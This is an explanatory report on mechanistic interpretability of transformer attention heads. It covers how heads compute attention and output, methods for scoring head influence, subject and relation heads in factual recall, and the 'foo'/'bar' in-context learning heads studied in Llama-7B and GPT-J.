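# Which attention heads carry attribute and similarity information in transformer models, across text and vision

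## What an attention head computes and how its influence is scored

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, and uses components called attention heads to pass information between them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are many vision models. Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and a few of them often have an outsized effect on the answer to a given question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, therefore put much work into finding these heads and working out what each one contributes.

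In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed that one pair of weight matrices in such heads extracts an attribute (a colour, a country, a class label), while another pair computes the similarity that determines where to read it from. Stating this claim exactly requires working through a head's arithmetic, and judging the evidence for it also requires considering how researchers selected the heads.

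### From tokens to the residual stream

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vision model splits the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, computes a vector from each, and then treats the patches like the tokens of a sentence, as Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *AttentionViz*. Each vector keeps its place in the sequence, called its position.

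The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. What a head adds in layer 5 is still there in layer 20, unless a layer in between removes it. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the stream at the last position by an output matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

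This report covers three kinds of model. A language model takes text and predicts the next token, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that describe it, and each patch of the picture can use information from every other patch. A vision-language model passes the image encoder's vectors through a small connector into a language model, called the language backbone, which processes them together with the text. The image usually comes before the question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that in that case the image positions cannot use information from the question, so what the backbone computes at those positions is the same for every question about that image.

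### The arithmetic of one head

Call the residual stream at position p, as it enters a layer, hₚ, and let t be the position doing the reading, usually the last one. A head has four learned matrices. The query matrix Q turns hₜ into a query, and the key matrix K turns each hₚ into a key. Their dot product is a match score, which a softmax over positions converts into attention weights:

sₚ = (Q hₜ) · (K hₚ) / √d

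αₚ = exp(sₚ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and r runs over all the positions that t can read. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The value matrix V and the output matrix O supply the content:

o = Σₚ αₚ · (O V hₚ)

The vector O V hₚ is the value-output vector of position p: what the head would add to the stream at t if it read only p. The head's actual output o is the weighted sum of these vectors. (Strictly, hₚ is a rescaled copy of the stream, because models normalise it before each layer.)

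Elhage and colleagues argue that the four matrices most textbooks describe separately do only two jobs. V produces a value at each position, the attention weights mix the values, and O transforms the mixture. Mixing is a weighted sum, so applying O before it gives the same result as applying O afterwards, and V and O always act as their product. Q and K likewise affect the computation only through a dot product, which depends on the single matrix QᵀK. Doubling every key and halving every query would change nothing the head does, which is a good reason not to read too much into a key on its own. Many recent models rotate queries and keys according to position before taking the dot product, so the combined matrix differs with the distance between t and p.

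Each head in a layer also contributes separately to the layer's output. Standard code concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head and summing the products gives the same result. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, but the algebra also holds for large models, and *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) still starts from the same two products per head.

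The idea that the two halves are independent does not carry over so easily. Both take their input from the same stream, and in a deep model earlier heads have written much of what is in it. An earlier head can change which positions a later head reads from, what information it takes from them, or both.

Many recent models also group keys and values, so that several heads share one K and one V while each keeps its own Q and its own block of O. Heads in a group can still attend to different places and write different things, but overwriting a stored key changes it for the whole group. In the vision-language model of *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), four heads share each set of keys. To alter only one head, the experimenters recompute its attention scores from the substitute keys and leave the stored keys unchanged.

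### A worked example

Suppose a model is given the invented prompt "The dog is brown. The cat is white. What colour is the dog?" Suppose also that earlier layers have stored information about "dog" at the position of "brown" and about "cat" at the position of "white", and that a head at the last position gives these two positions match scores of 2 and 0 and no weight to the rest. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the attention weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If each position's value-output vector, before weighting, adds 3 to the logit of its own colour, the head adds 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 to the logit of "brown" and 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 to the logit of "white".

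If the question is about the cat instead, only the query at the last position changes. Both colour words come before the question, so their keys and value-output vectors do not depend on it. The new query swaps the two words' match scores, and therefore their attention weights.

| Question | Weight on "brown" position | Weight on "white" position | Added to "brown" | Added to "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
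| Dog | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.36 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 2.64 |

If the two colours were equally likely before this head and no other word had any probability, the head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.91.

Elhage and colleagues found that this arrangement causes errors in their one-layer models. The position a head attends to determines what it writes, and the position it attends from affects only how strongly it writes it. A head that looks back at "keep" to help complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

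### Scores that need only one run

A head ranking orders a model's heads by some score of their influence on a task. The simplest score is the attention weight, which is 0.88 on "brown" in the example. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the attention pattern as the half of a head that anyone can plot and read, and the value-output side as the opaque half. The attention weight doesn't measure what the opaque half does, so a head can put nearly all its weight on the right word and write nothing useful from it. Averaging the weights over heads makes the score less reliable. In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) asked the vision-language model LLaVA for the colour of a dog in a photograph, and the attention weight averaged over all heads was higher on a pillow than on the dog. This is only one picture, and it is stronger evidence against the average than against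 the weights of a well-chosen head.

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, examines the content of an internal vector by multiplying it by the model's output matrix and seeing which words score highest. For the value-output vector at "brown", the top word should be "brown". A narrower version looks up only the answer's logit, here 2.64. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. With either version, a head whose output is a signal for a later head, rather than one that promotes any word, may project to nonsense and still be essential. Image encoders often have no word output, so the method needs a substitute such as a classifier's scores.

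The log-probability increase takes account of what the stream already contains. For an answer b, a head output o and the stream h entering the layer at the last position, it is

S = log p(b | h + o) − log p(b | h)

where p(b | x) is the probability that b gets when one multiplies x by the output matrix and applies the softmax. In the example S is log 0.91 − log 0.50, or about 0.60. Replacing o with one position's weighted value-output vector gives a score for that position, which is how one gets a heat map over image patches. The cost is low: LLaVA divides an image into 24 by 24 patches, so testing every patch by intervention takes 577 runs of the model, and this takes one.

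*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) introduced the score for single neurons and motivated it with a small calculation. With four words at logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.03. Adding 3 to its logit and 1 to the others raises this to 0.20, and doubling those additions raises it to 0.64. Adding 6 and 4 instead of 3 and 1 also gives 0.20, because only differences between logits matter. The amount a vector adds to the answer word's logit is therefore a poor guide to its influence by itself. Yu and Ananiadou tested several scores on Llama-7B, using each to choose ten feed-forward neurons per question and setting those neurons to zero. The correct answer's average probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with log-probability increase, to 10.0% with the plain increase in probability, and to 10.8% with a score that ignored the existing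 residual stream. The advantage of log-probability increase was modest, and the test did not involve heads.

Because the score takes the existing stream into account, it also depends on order. A head looks unimportant if earlier heads have already produced most of the same effect. If "brown" had already been at 0.90 before the head in the example, the same output would have scored 0.09 instead of 0.60.

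A larger limitation is that log-probability increase measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that acts by changing a later head's input scores close to zero. Yu and Ananiadou therefore needed a second method to find the neurons that activate the ones their score had identified. The score can also overstate a head's influence, because a later layer can cancel what the head wrote.

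### Scores that need an intervention

Ablation removes a head's contribution, reruns the model and measures the damage, including indirect effects. The result depends on what replaces the head's output. In the worked example, the head's average output over the two questions adds 1.5 each to "brown" and "white", so it favours colour words in general without choosing between them. Mean ablation replaces the output with this average, which keeps the general boost to colour words and removes only the part that depends on the question. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction and treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete contribution.

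Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 for five random heads.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes ways ablation can go wrong, using GPT-2 small and a task of copying a repeated word sequence. One was an error found in existing code, which zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. This removed part of the combined output of all the heads instead of the output of one head. The resulting scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the top five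 heads shared no heads. Accuracy was also a poor measure of a head's influence. The model got 99.5% of the copying task right and none of a set of sums, so removing an important head could leave both figures unchanged even though the log-probability of the right answer changed.

With the code corrected, removing one of the top five heads lowered log-probability by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for random heads. Huang could not show that these heads served copying in particular. A test of whether removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, relative to removing random heads, gave a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun. Ablation can also understate a head's role, because a model may have backup heads that take over when that head is removed.

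Patching replaces an internal value with the one from another prompt. Putting the head's output from the cat question into the run on the dog question makes "white" the top answer, with a probability of 0.91. The replacement comes from a real run, so it is less likely than a zero to push the model into a state it never normally enters. But patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a head that makes the model answer with a colour if the head does so equally for dog and cat.

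Removing an effect and reproducing it are also separate tests. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, changed the counts of two symbols in a prompt and measured how far Pythia-410M, a small language model, shifted its preference between two answer words. With one ordering of the symbols, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, and patching that head came within 3% of reproducing it. With another ordering, zeroing a set of twelve heads removed 66% of the shift, and patching them missed reproducing it by 24%. Twelve heads chosen by a different rule did better on removal, at 70%, but worse on reproduction, missing by 35%, so the two tests disagree about which set is more influential.

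Patching can measure either a head's total effect or its direct effect. *HydraHead* (2026) isolates the direct effect by holding all later attention outputs at their original values. Full patching takes a lot of compute in large models, so many researchers estimate its results from gradients instead. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, these estimates agree well with full patching on the strongest heads but not on the complete ranking.

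To form their hypothesis, Yu and Ananiadou kept the heads that ranked in the top ten both by ablation and by log-probability increase. Using both scores guards against some accidents of either method, but it also favours heads that write the answer directly. Any such head will have the answer in its weighted value-output vectors, because the log-probability score selects for this. The finding that value-output matrices carry the attribute is therefore partly a result of how the heads were chosen. The selection doesn't guarantee a corresponding result for the query-key matrices, so the claim about similarity needs other evidence.

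## Recalling a fact: heads that read attributes off a subject

A model that completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" has to get the word from its weights, because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers call the Colosseum the subject, "is in the country of" the relation and Italy the attribute. Such prompts are a useful test of Yu and Ananiadou's proposal because they have only one subject. When the attribute is in the prompt, as with the brown dog and the white cat, a head can get the right answer by attending to the right place. Here the model has to select "Italy" over "Rome" or "gladiators", even though all three are associated with the same subject.

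### Enrichment, relation, extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), is the most influential account of how language models recall facts. They studied the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), testing each on about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly.

Their main tool was attention knockout. To stop the last position from reading the subject, they set the match scores for the subject's positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model. Blocking the relation's words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, with the peak in fairly early layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the peak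 in later layers. Part of that 60% is an artefact, because both models do badly when the last position cannot read the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. With the first token left readable, the subject's peak was about 40% and still came in later layers than the relation's.

From this and further experiments Geva and colleagues derived three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the subject's last token, they add information about many of its attributes at once.
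2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. Later attention layers extract the attribute from the subject's position to the last one.

For the first step, they projected the stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 words occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward parts at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention parts cut it by less than 30%.

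This step differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Early feed-forward parts mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention parts mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One of their three tests at first gave a conflicting result, since cutting those attention parts out of a partly restored run changed little. They give more weight to a later test that zeroed each part's output.

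For the third step, Geva and colleagues projected what each attention layer adds at the last position onto the vocabulary, and counted an extraction event whenever the top word matched the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for feed-forward layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, GPT-2's rate fell to about 30%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position but first in the attention output, so the attention layers were not just passing on a word that was already prominent.

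### Facts in the value-output matrices

To find which weights do the extracting, Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's value-output matrix by the model's word embeddings on both sides. This gives a score for every pair of words, showing which words the head would promote if it read a given word. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads.

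Seven GPT-2 heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts. Geva and colleagues call them "knowledge hubs", and their strongest mappings cover hundreds of associations. One head links Helsinki to Finnish and Minneapolis to Minnesota. Another links Dublin to Irish and Korea to Seoul. A third maps pieces of names, such as "Sven" to Swedish and "Hiro" to Japanese. The mappings are rough (one strong pair is Vietnamese and Thai), and for most extraction events no head had a matching entry. This is only weak evidence against the idea that heads store these associations, because the mappings were computed from raw word embeddings, while the heads read subjects that earlier layers have enriched.

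Geva and colleagues describe the last position as sending a relation query to the subject, which would mean that the question controls what the heads extract. But they measured extraction on whole attention layers. A layer sums the outputs of all its heads, so the total can favour "Italy" even if no single head selects it.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads one at a time. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, and wrote 106 prompts by hand covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models.

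A head's direct logit attribution (its addition to the answer's logit) splits into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's. Chughtai and colleagues averaged both parts over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head for that relation if the subject's part was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and the edge of the mixed class is fuzzy. Among the ten heads contributing most to each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed.

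Each subject head extracts one kind of attribute from the enriched representation of a subject. Head 9 in layer 21, for example, gives "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "tennis" for Roger Federer, "fight" for the Colosseum, and nothing clear for Stephen Hawking. These heads also "misfire". One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Jordan is from.

Relation heads attend to words such as "country" and promote many countries, not specifically the right one. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects did little harm on average, as expected if those outputs contain almost nothing about the subject.

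Mixed heads draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's. For the Colosseum prompt, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's. The contribution from the relation's tokens also favours "Italy" over other countries, probably because earlier heads have copied information about the Colosseum to those tokens.

### How partial signals add up

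The three kinds of head produce the right answer because their outputs add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "gladiators", that relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "Egypt", and that these five words are the only candidates and all start at 0. Either set of heads alone gives "Italy" a probability of 0.31, tied with two other words. Together they give it a logit of 4, against 2 for each of the others, and a probability of 0.65, even though no single component selects the attribute of the Colosseum that is a country.

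After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranks "France" first, followed by "Belgium", a country with no connection to the tower, and "Paris", which isn't a country. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a theoretical one-layer model without feed-forward parts, in which a subject head and a relation head together produce the right attribute. The construction proves that this scheme can work, but it doesn't show that large models use it.

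Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%, leaving out several components that push against the answer. The averages hide large differences. Chughtai and colleagues also cut each group's direct path to the output, leaving its effects on later layers in place, and measured the rise in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the answer):

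| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Relation heads matter most for countries and hardly at all for nutrients. A ranking of heads based on one relation is therefore a poor guide to another, even with the same model and scoring method.

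The subject heads are the most informative about Yu and Ananiadou's division of labour. Their value-output matrices do nearly all the selecting. A sport head outputs a sport whatever the prompt asks, because its matrices pick out sports. The query-key match only has to find the subject. One head that promotes only basketball does attend less to athletes from other sports, but that preference comes from the key, not from the question. Some subject heads also attended more or less strongly depending on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues could interpret this in only a few cases, all involving countries, such as a head that attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city.

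### A check that does not look for the answer

Direct logit attribution has the same selection bias as log-probability increase. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) avoided this bias in *InversionView*. They trained a second network to generate texts from a head's output, ran the texts through the original model, and kept those that closely reproduced the output. If many different texts give a head nearly the same output, the output can contain only what those texts have in common, so the researchers read the texts they kept to find the common element.

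They applied this to 25 heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, chosen by how much of the residual stream their outputs account for, not by whether they favour the answer. Six heads carried information only about the relation, and five only about the subject. The other 14 varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes carrying both. This is a looser mixture than the one Chughtai and colleagues describe, where a head reads from the subject and the relation at once.

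The heads that read the subject mostly carried its best-known attribute, whether or not the prompt was about that attribute. On a prompt about who owns a product, one head's output meant roughly "related to audio". When the subject was the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another carried the region he came from. Huang and colleagues found no reliable sign that the relation in the prompt changed what these heads took from the subject. They suggest that Geva's layer-level results reflect the sum of the heads' outputs.

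The two studies used the same model, and their heads overlap. Geva and colleagues print sample mappings for three of their seven hubs, and all three are among Huang and colleagues' 25 heads, after adjusting for numbering (Geva and colleagues count layers and heads from 1, Huang and colleagues from 0). The hub that links Korea to Seoul carried "related to the Philippines" on one prompt, which fits its mappings well, but on another it carried only the relation "performs on". So a list of associations from a head's weights only partly describes what the head does.

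Only 36% of the generated texts in this check reproduced the target output closely enough to count, so the samples may miss some kinds of text. The check also covered only 25 of the model's 1,200 heads, and Huang and colleagues warn that other heads may well use the relation as a query.

### Predicting a head's role from its weights

If value-output matrices determine the kind of attribute a head reads, it should be possible to identify a country-to-capital head without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this for 20 relations in six models in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They built the same kind of word-pair table for every head and checked how often it ranked the right word near the top, such as "Paris" for "France". They counted a head as implementing a relation if this happened for at least 15% of the pairs.

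In Llama-3.1-8B, these scores correlated at 0.85 with how often the heads promoted the capital when the model read about a country. The correlation was weaker for some other relations, down to 0.36 for finding the last letter of a word. Elhelo and Geva then zeroed the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B. Accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 0.9. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 0.95. Zeroing the highest-scoring heads often did less damage in Llama-3.1 models.

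This is strong evidence for the value-output half of the proposal, since a method that ignores queries and keys finds the heads the model depends on to answer a question. It doesn't settle the query-key half, because zeroing a head removes its attention pattern along with its content, and Elhelo and Geva leave the query-key matrices to future work. Their results also count against a small, distinct set of fact heads, since scores for a relation decline gradually across many heads, and many heads implement several relations. In GPT-2 small, the method found 25 previously unreported heads that copy names or map countries to capitals.

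### Does the question decide which heads read the subject?

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers on the heads' outputs just before the answer to identify which of five relations a text expresses. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, accuracy was about 90% with the full outputs, but only about 65% with the portion that each head read from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%. Some of that 65% presumably reflects the subject itself, because some relations are more likely for a person and others for a river. The result fits the additive account, in which most information about the relation comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

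Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* that the question plays a larger role in which heads attend to the subject. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", preceded by five completed examples, and changed either the relation (here, "played for") or the year. At every layer of every model, changing the relation altered which heads attended to the subject far more than changing the year did.

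To test whether this affected the answer, they selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation. Then, using facts that had played no part in the selection, they removed only what these heads carried over from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads with contributions of similar size.

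So in these models, the claim that subject heads read the subject regardless of the question needs qualifying. The value-output matrices can still fix what each head extracts, while the question raises some heads' attention and lowers others'. Niwa and colleagues showed only that the answer depends on heads whose attention varies with the question. They did not test this explanation directly by giving a head the attention weights from another relation and checking whether the answer changed to match.

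They also found that heads contribute in ways direct logit attribution would miss. When they transplanted what the last position reads from the year itself, the model recovered 37–49% of its preference for the right year's answer, but at most 1% if they froze the feed-forward layers at that position. The feed-forward layers use the date supplied by the attention heads to produce the club.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues, who saw relation heads behave differently in two Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9b, but not in Pythia-2.8b, a relation head often promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation's words. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same list of sports for every athlete.

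## Learning the labels "foo" and "bar" from examples

A model recalls facts from its weights, but in-context learning draws the answer from the prompt, which contains a few labeled inputs followed by a new one to label. The model isn't retrained, so it has to infer the task within a single run.

If the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model can do well without learning much from the examples, because training has already linked those words to kinds of sentence. Yu and Ananiadou therefore used "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no clue to the classes. Their February 2024 experiments on this task led to their hypothesis about value-output and query-key matrices.

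### One head in GPT-2 large

They started with the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", which GPT-2 large correctly continues with "foo". For head 0 in layer 22, one of the most important heads on this prompt, they projected the vectors at each label onto the vocabulary. These are some of the top words:

| Label position | Value-output vector | Key vector |
|---|---|---|
| "bar" after "love" | BAR, Barron, Bars | kisses, love, charms |
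| "bar" after "like" | BAR, Barron, Barbie | style, oriented, like |
| "foo" after "eight" | foo, Foo, Foley | foo, blah, french |
| "foo" after "two" | foo, Foo, Goo | infinity, three, two, twelve |

The top words for the query vector at the last position included "first", "1" and "one". The value-output vectors at the four label positions contained the label, and most of the keys contained information about the example before it. This suggested to Yu and Ananiadou that the head compares "one" with each example and copies the label of the best match.

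The value-output column is much cleaner than the key column. None of the twelve words listed for the key after "eight" is a number. A list of words also can't show that a key and a query match, because the attention weight depends on their dot product.

A longer prompt has the same pattern. It labelled two business stories "bar" and two sports stories "foo", and then gave a report on Liverpool's football team. In head 13 of layer 23, the key at the first "bar" projected to "Bloomberg", "Investor" and "JPMorgan". The key at the first "foo" projected to "Liverpool" and "Spanish", both related to the story before that label. The query's top words were mostly meaningless fragments, but one was "iverpool". If this head matched anything, it may have matched the club's name rather than the topic of sport.

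### Removing the "foo" heads and the "bar" heads

For the main experiments, Yu and Ananiadou used Llama-7B and GPT-J and five datasets: financial statements, news stories, Amazon reviews, comments that may contain hate speech, and film reviews. Each prompt had two examples of each class and a test sentence. A prompt whose correct answer is "foo" has the form "S0: bar S1: bar S2: foo S3: foo S4:", where each S is a sentence and S2, S3 and S4 belong to the same class. Swapping the two labels makes "bar" the correct answer.

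In this design, the last two examples before the test sentence always share its class. A model could score 100% by repeating the most recent label without using the sentences at all, so high accuracy on these prompts is weak evidence that the model has learned which label belongs to which class.

Requiring a place in the top ten by both zero ablation and log-probability increase left six heads that favour "foo" and six that favour "bar" in each model. Yu and Ananiadou call them fooheads and barheads, and together in-context heads. The twelve make up 1.2% of Llama-7B's heads and 2.7% of GPT-J's. Zeroing one group at a time gave these accuracies, averaged over the datasets:

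| Model | Correct label | Intact | Without "foo" heads | Without "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

In the paper's best-known result, removing about 1% of heads cuts accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The 24.4% is the average of the four cases where the removed heads were those for the correct label (0.01%, 35.4%, 10.6% and 51.4%). In the other four cases, accuracy rose to about 99%.

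A score of 0.01% means the model nearly always answers "bar", since a model that had lost the task and guessed at random between the two labels would score 50%. This experiment is good causal evidence that the heads bias the choice between the labels, because the effect is very large and goes in the expected direction in all eight cases.

This is much weaker evidence that in-context learning as a whole depends on these heads. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, GPT-J still gets 75% right without its "bar" heads, compared with 88% when intact. Llama-7B gets 50% without its "foo" heads, the same as always answering "bar". But even in Llama-7B, the sentences may still affect the log-probabilities, and a constant bias towards "bar" may hide the effect. Removing all twelve heads together, or twelve random ones, would have helped to settle this, but the reported figures only cover removing one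 group at a time.

### Where the label information is

To find out what the heads write, Yu and Ananiadou scored the value-output vector v at each position by how much it favours "foo" over "bar":

M = log p(foo | v) − log p(bar | v)

Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so its denominator cancels and M is the difference between the two logits. A positive M favours "foo" and a negative one favours "bar". Multiplying v by its attention weight multiplies M by the same number, so the value-output matrices determine which label a position supports and the attention weight determines how strongly.

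The label positions supplied 99.1% of the heads' total weighted score. In GPT-J, "foo" positions in the "foo" heads scored between 0.23 and 0.31 depending on the dataset, and "bar" positions in the "bar" heads scored between −0.16 and −0.23. The other combinations of position and head scored close to zero. These scores were measured in the intact model. Selection bias could explain why the heads' outputs contain label information, but not why nearly all of that information comes from the label positions.

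Separating the attention weight from the content shows that the two groups of heads work differently. These are averages for prompts whose correct label is "foo", with M taken before weighting:

| Heads | Attention to "foo" | Attention to "bar" | M at "foo" | M at "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" heads | 0.742 | 0.047 | 0.613 | −0.574 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" heads | 0.369 | 0.195 | −0.075 | −0.658 |
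| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.540 | 0.037 | 0.958 | 0.099 |
| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.219 | 0.203 | −0.253 | −1.656 |

The "foo" heads in Llama-7B fit the hypothesis best. Their value-output matrices copy either label with nearly equal strength, and the heads favour "foo" only because they give the "foo" positions almost sixteen times as much attention as the "bar" positions. In GPT-J's "foo" heads, attention and content both favour "foo".

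The output of the "bar" heads depends more on the content at each position than on how much they attend to it. In Llama-7B, these heads attend more to the "foo" positions, but write almost nothing from there that distinguishes the two labels. In GPT-J, they attend about equally to the "foo" and "bar" positions and write "bar" from both, though far more strongly from the "bar" positions. They resemble the subject heads in fact recall in this respect.

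### Exchanging the labels

If the query-key match selects the label, exchanging the labels should change where the heads attend. Yu and Ananiadou compared the two kinds of prompt in Llama-7B and found that attention to "foo" positions fell by 22% in the "foo" heads and by 44% in the "bar" heads, while attention to "bar" positions rose by 125% and 91%, respectively. Attention in GPT-J changed in the same directions.

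The weighted scores moved the same way as attention in all eight combinations of model, head group and label. The unweighted scores moved the opposite way in seven of the eight. Yu and Ananiadou concluded that the change in attention is the main cause of the model's switch from "foo" to "bar".

The evidence for this step is correlational. Changing the prompt changed attention and output together, but the attention weights were never changed alone. Grouping positions by label also makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a head always gives 0.9 of its attention to the last two labels and 0.1 to the first two. If the last two labels are "foo" and the first two are "bar", swapping them cuts the head's attention to "foo" from 0.9 to 0.1, although it still attends to the same positions. The swap changes only the content at those positions, which is the input to the value-output matrices.

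Applying the reported percentages to the average weights gives a rough picture of attention by place:

| Heads | First two labels, answer "foo" | Last two labels, answer "foo" | First two labels, answer "bar" | Last two labels, answer "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" heads | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" heads | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
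| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On average, the attention of Llama-7B's "bar" heads hardly moves, like that of the imagined head. The model's "foo" heads follow the word "foo" back to the start of the prompt, even though the examples there belong to the wrong class. Their query-key match must therefore depend on the label itself as well as on sentence similarity. In a later patching test, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that swapping labels changes the answer through the values at the label positions, while changing an example's sentence changes it through the keys.

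Heads that attend to labels may also help the model recognise which labels are possible, a simpler task than matching sentences. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that do this from heads that help the model choose the right label. The first group attended to the labels in the examples, and the second mostly to the test sentence.

### The two-tower hypothesis

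Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to a two-tower model, which is common in search and recommendation. One tower is a network that turns a search query into a vector, the other is a network that turns each item into a vector, and training adjusts both so that matching pairs have a large dot product. Learning such a measure of similarity is called metric learning. In an in-context head, the query matrix is the tower for the last position and the key matrix is the tower for the labelled examples. The analogy covers only what the matrices compute, because they were trained through ordinary next-word prediction. Yu and Ananiadou later extended the account to photographs.

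The full hypothesis has three steps:

1. In shallow layers, each label position collects features of the example before it. The last position collects a mixture: X% from the test sentence, Y% from nearby examples and Z% from distant ones.
2. In the in-context heads, the query-key matrices compare this mixture with the features at each label position.
3. The value-output matrices extract the labels, and the best-matching positions contribute most to the answer.

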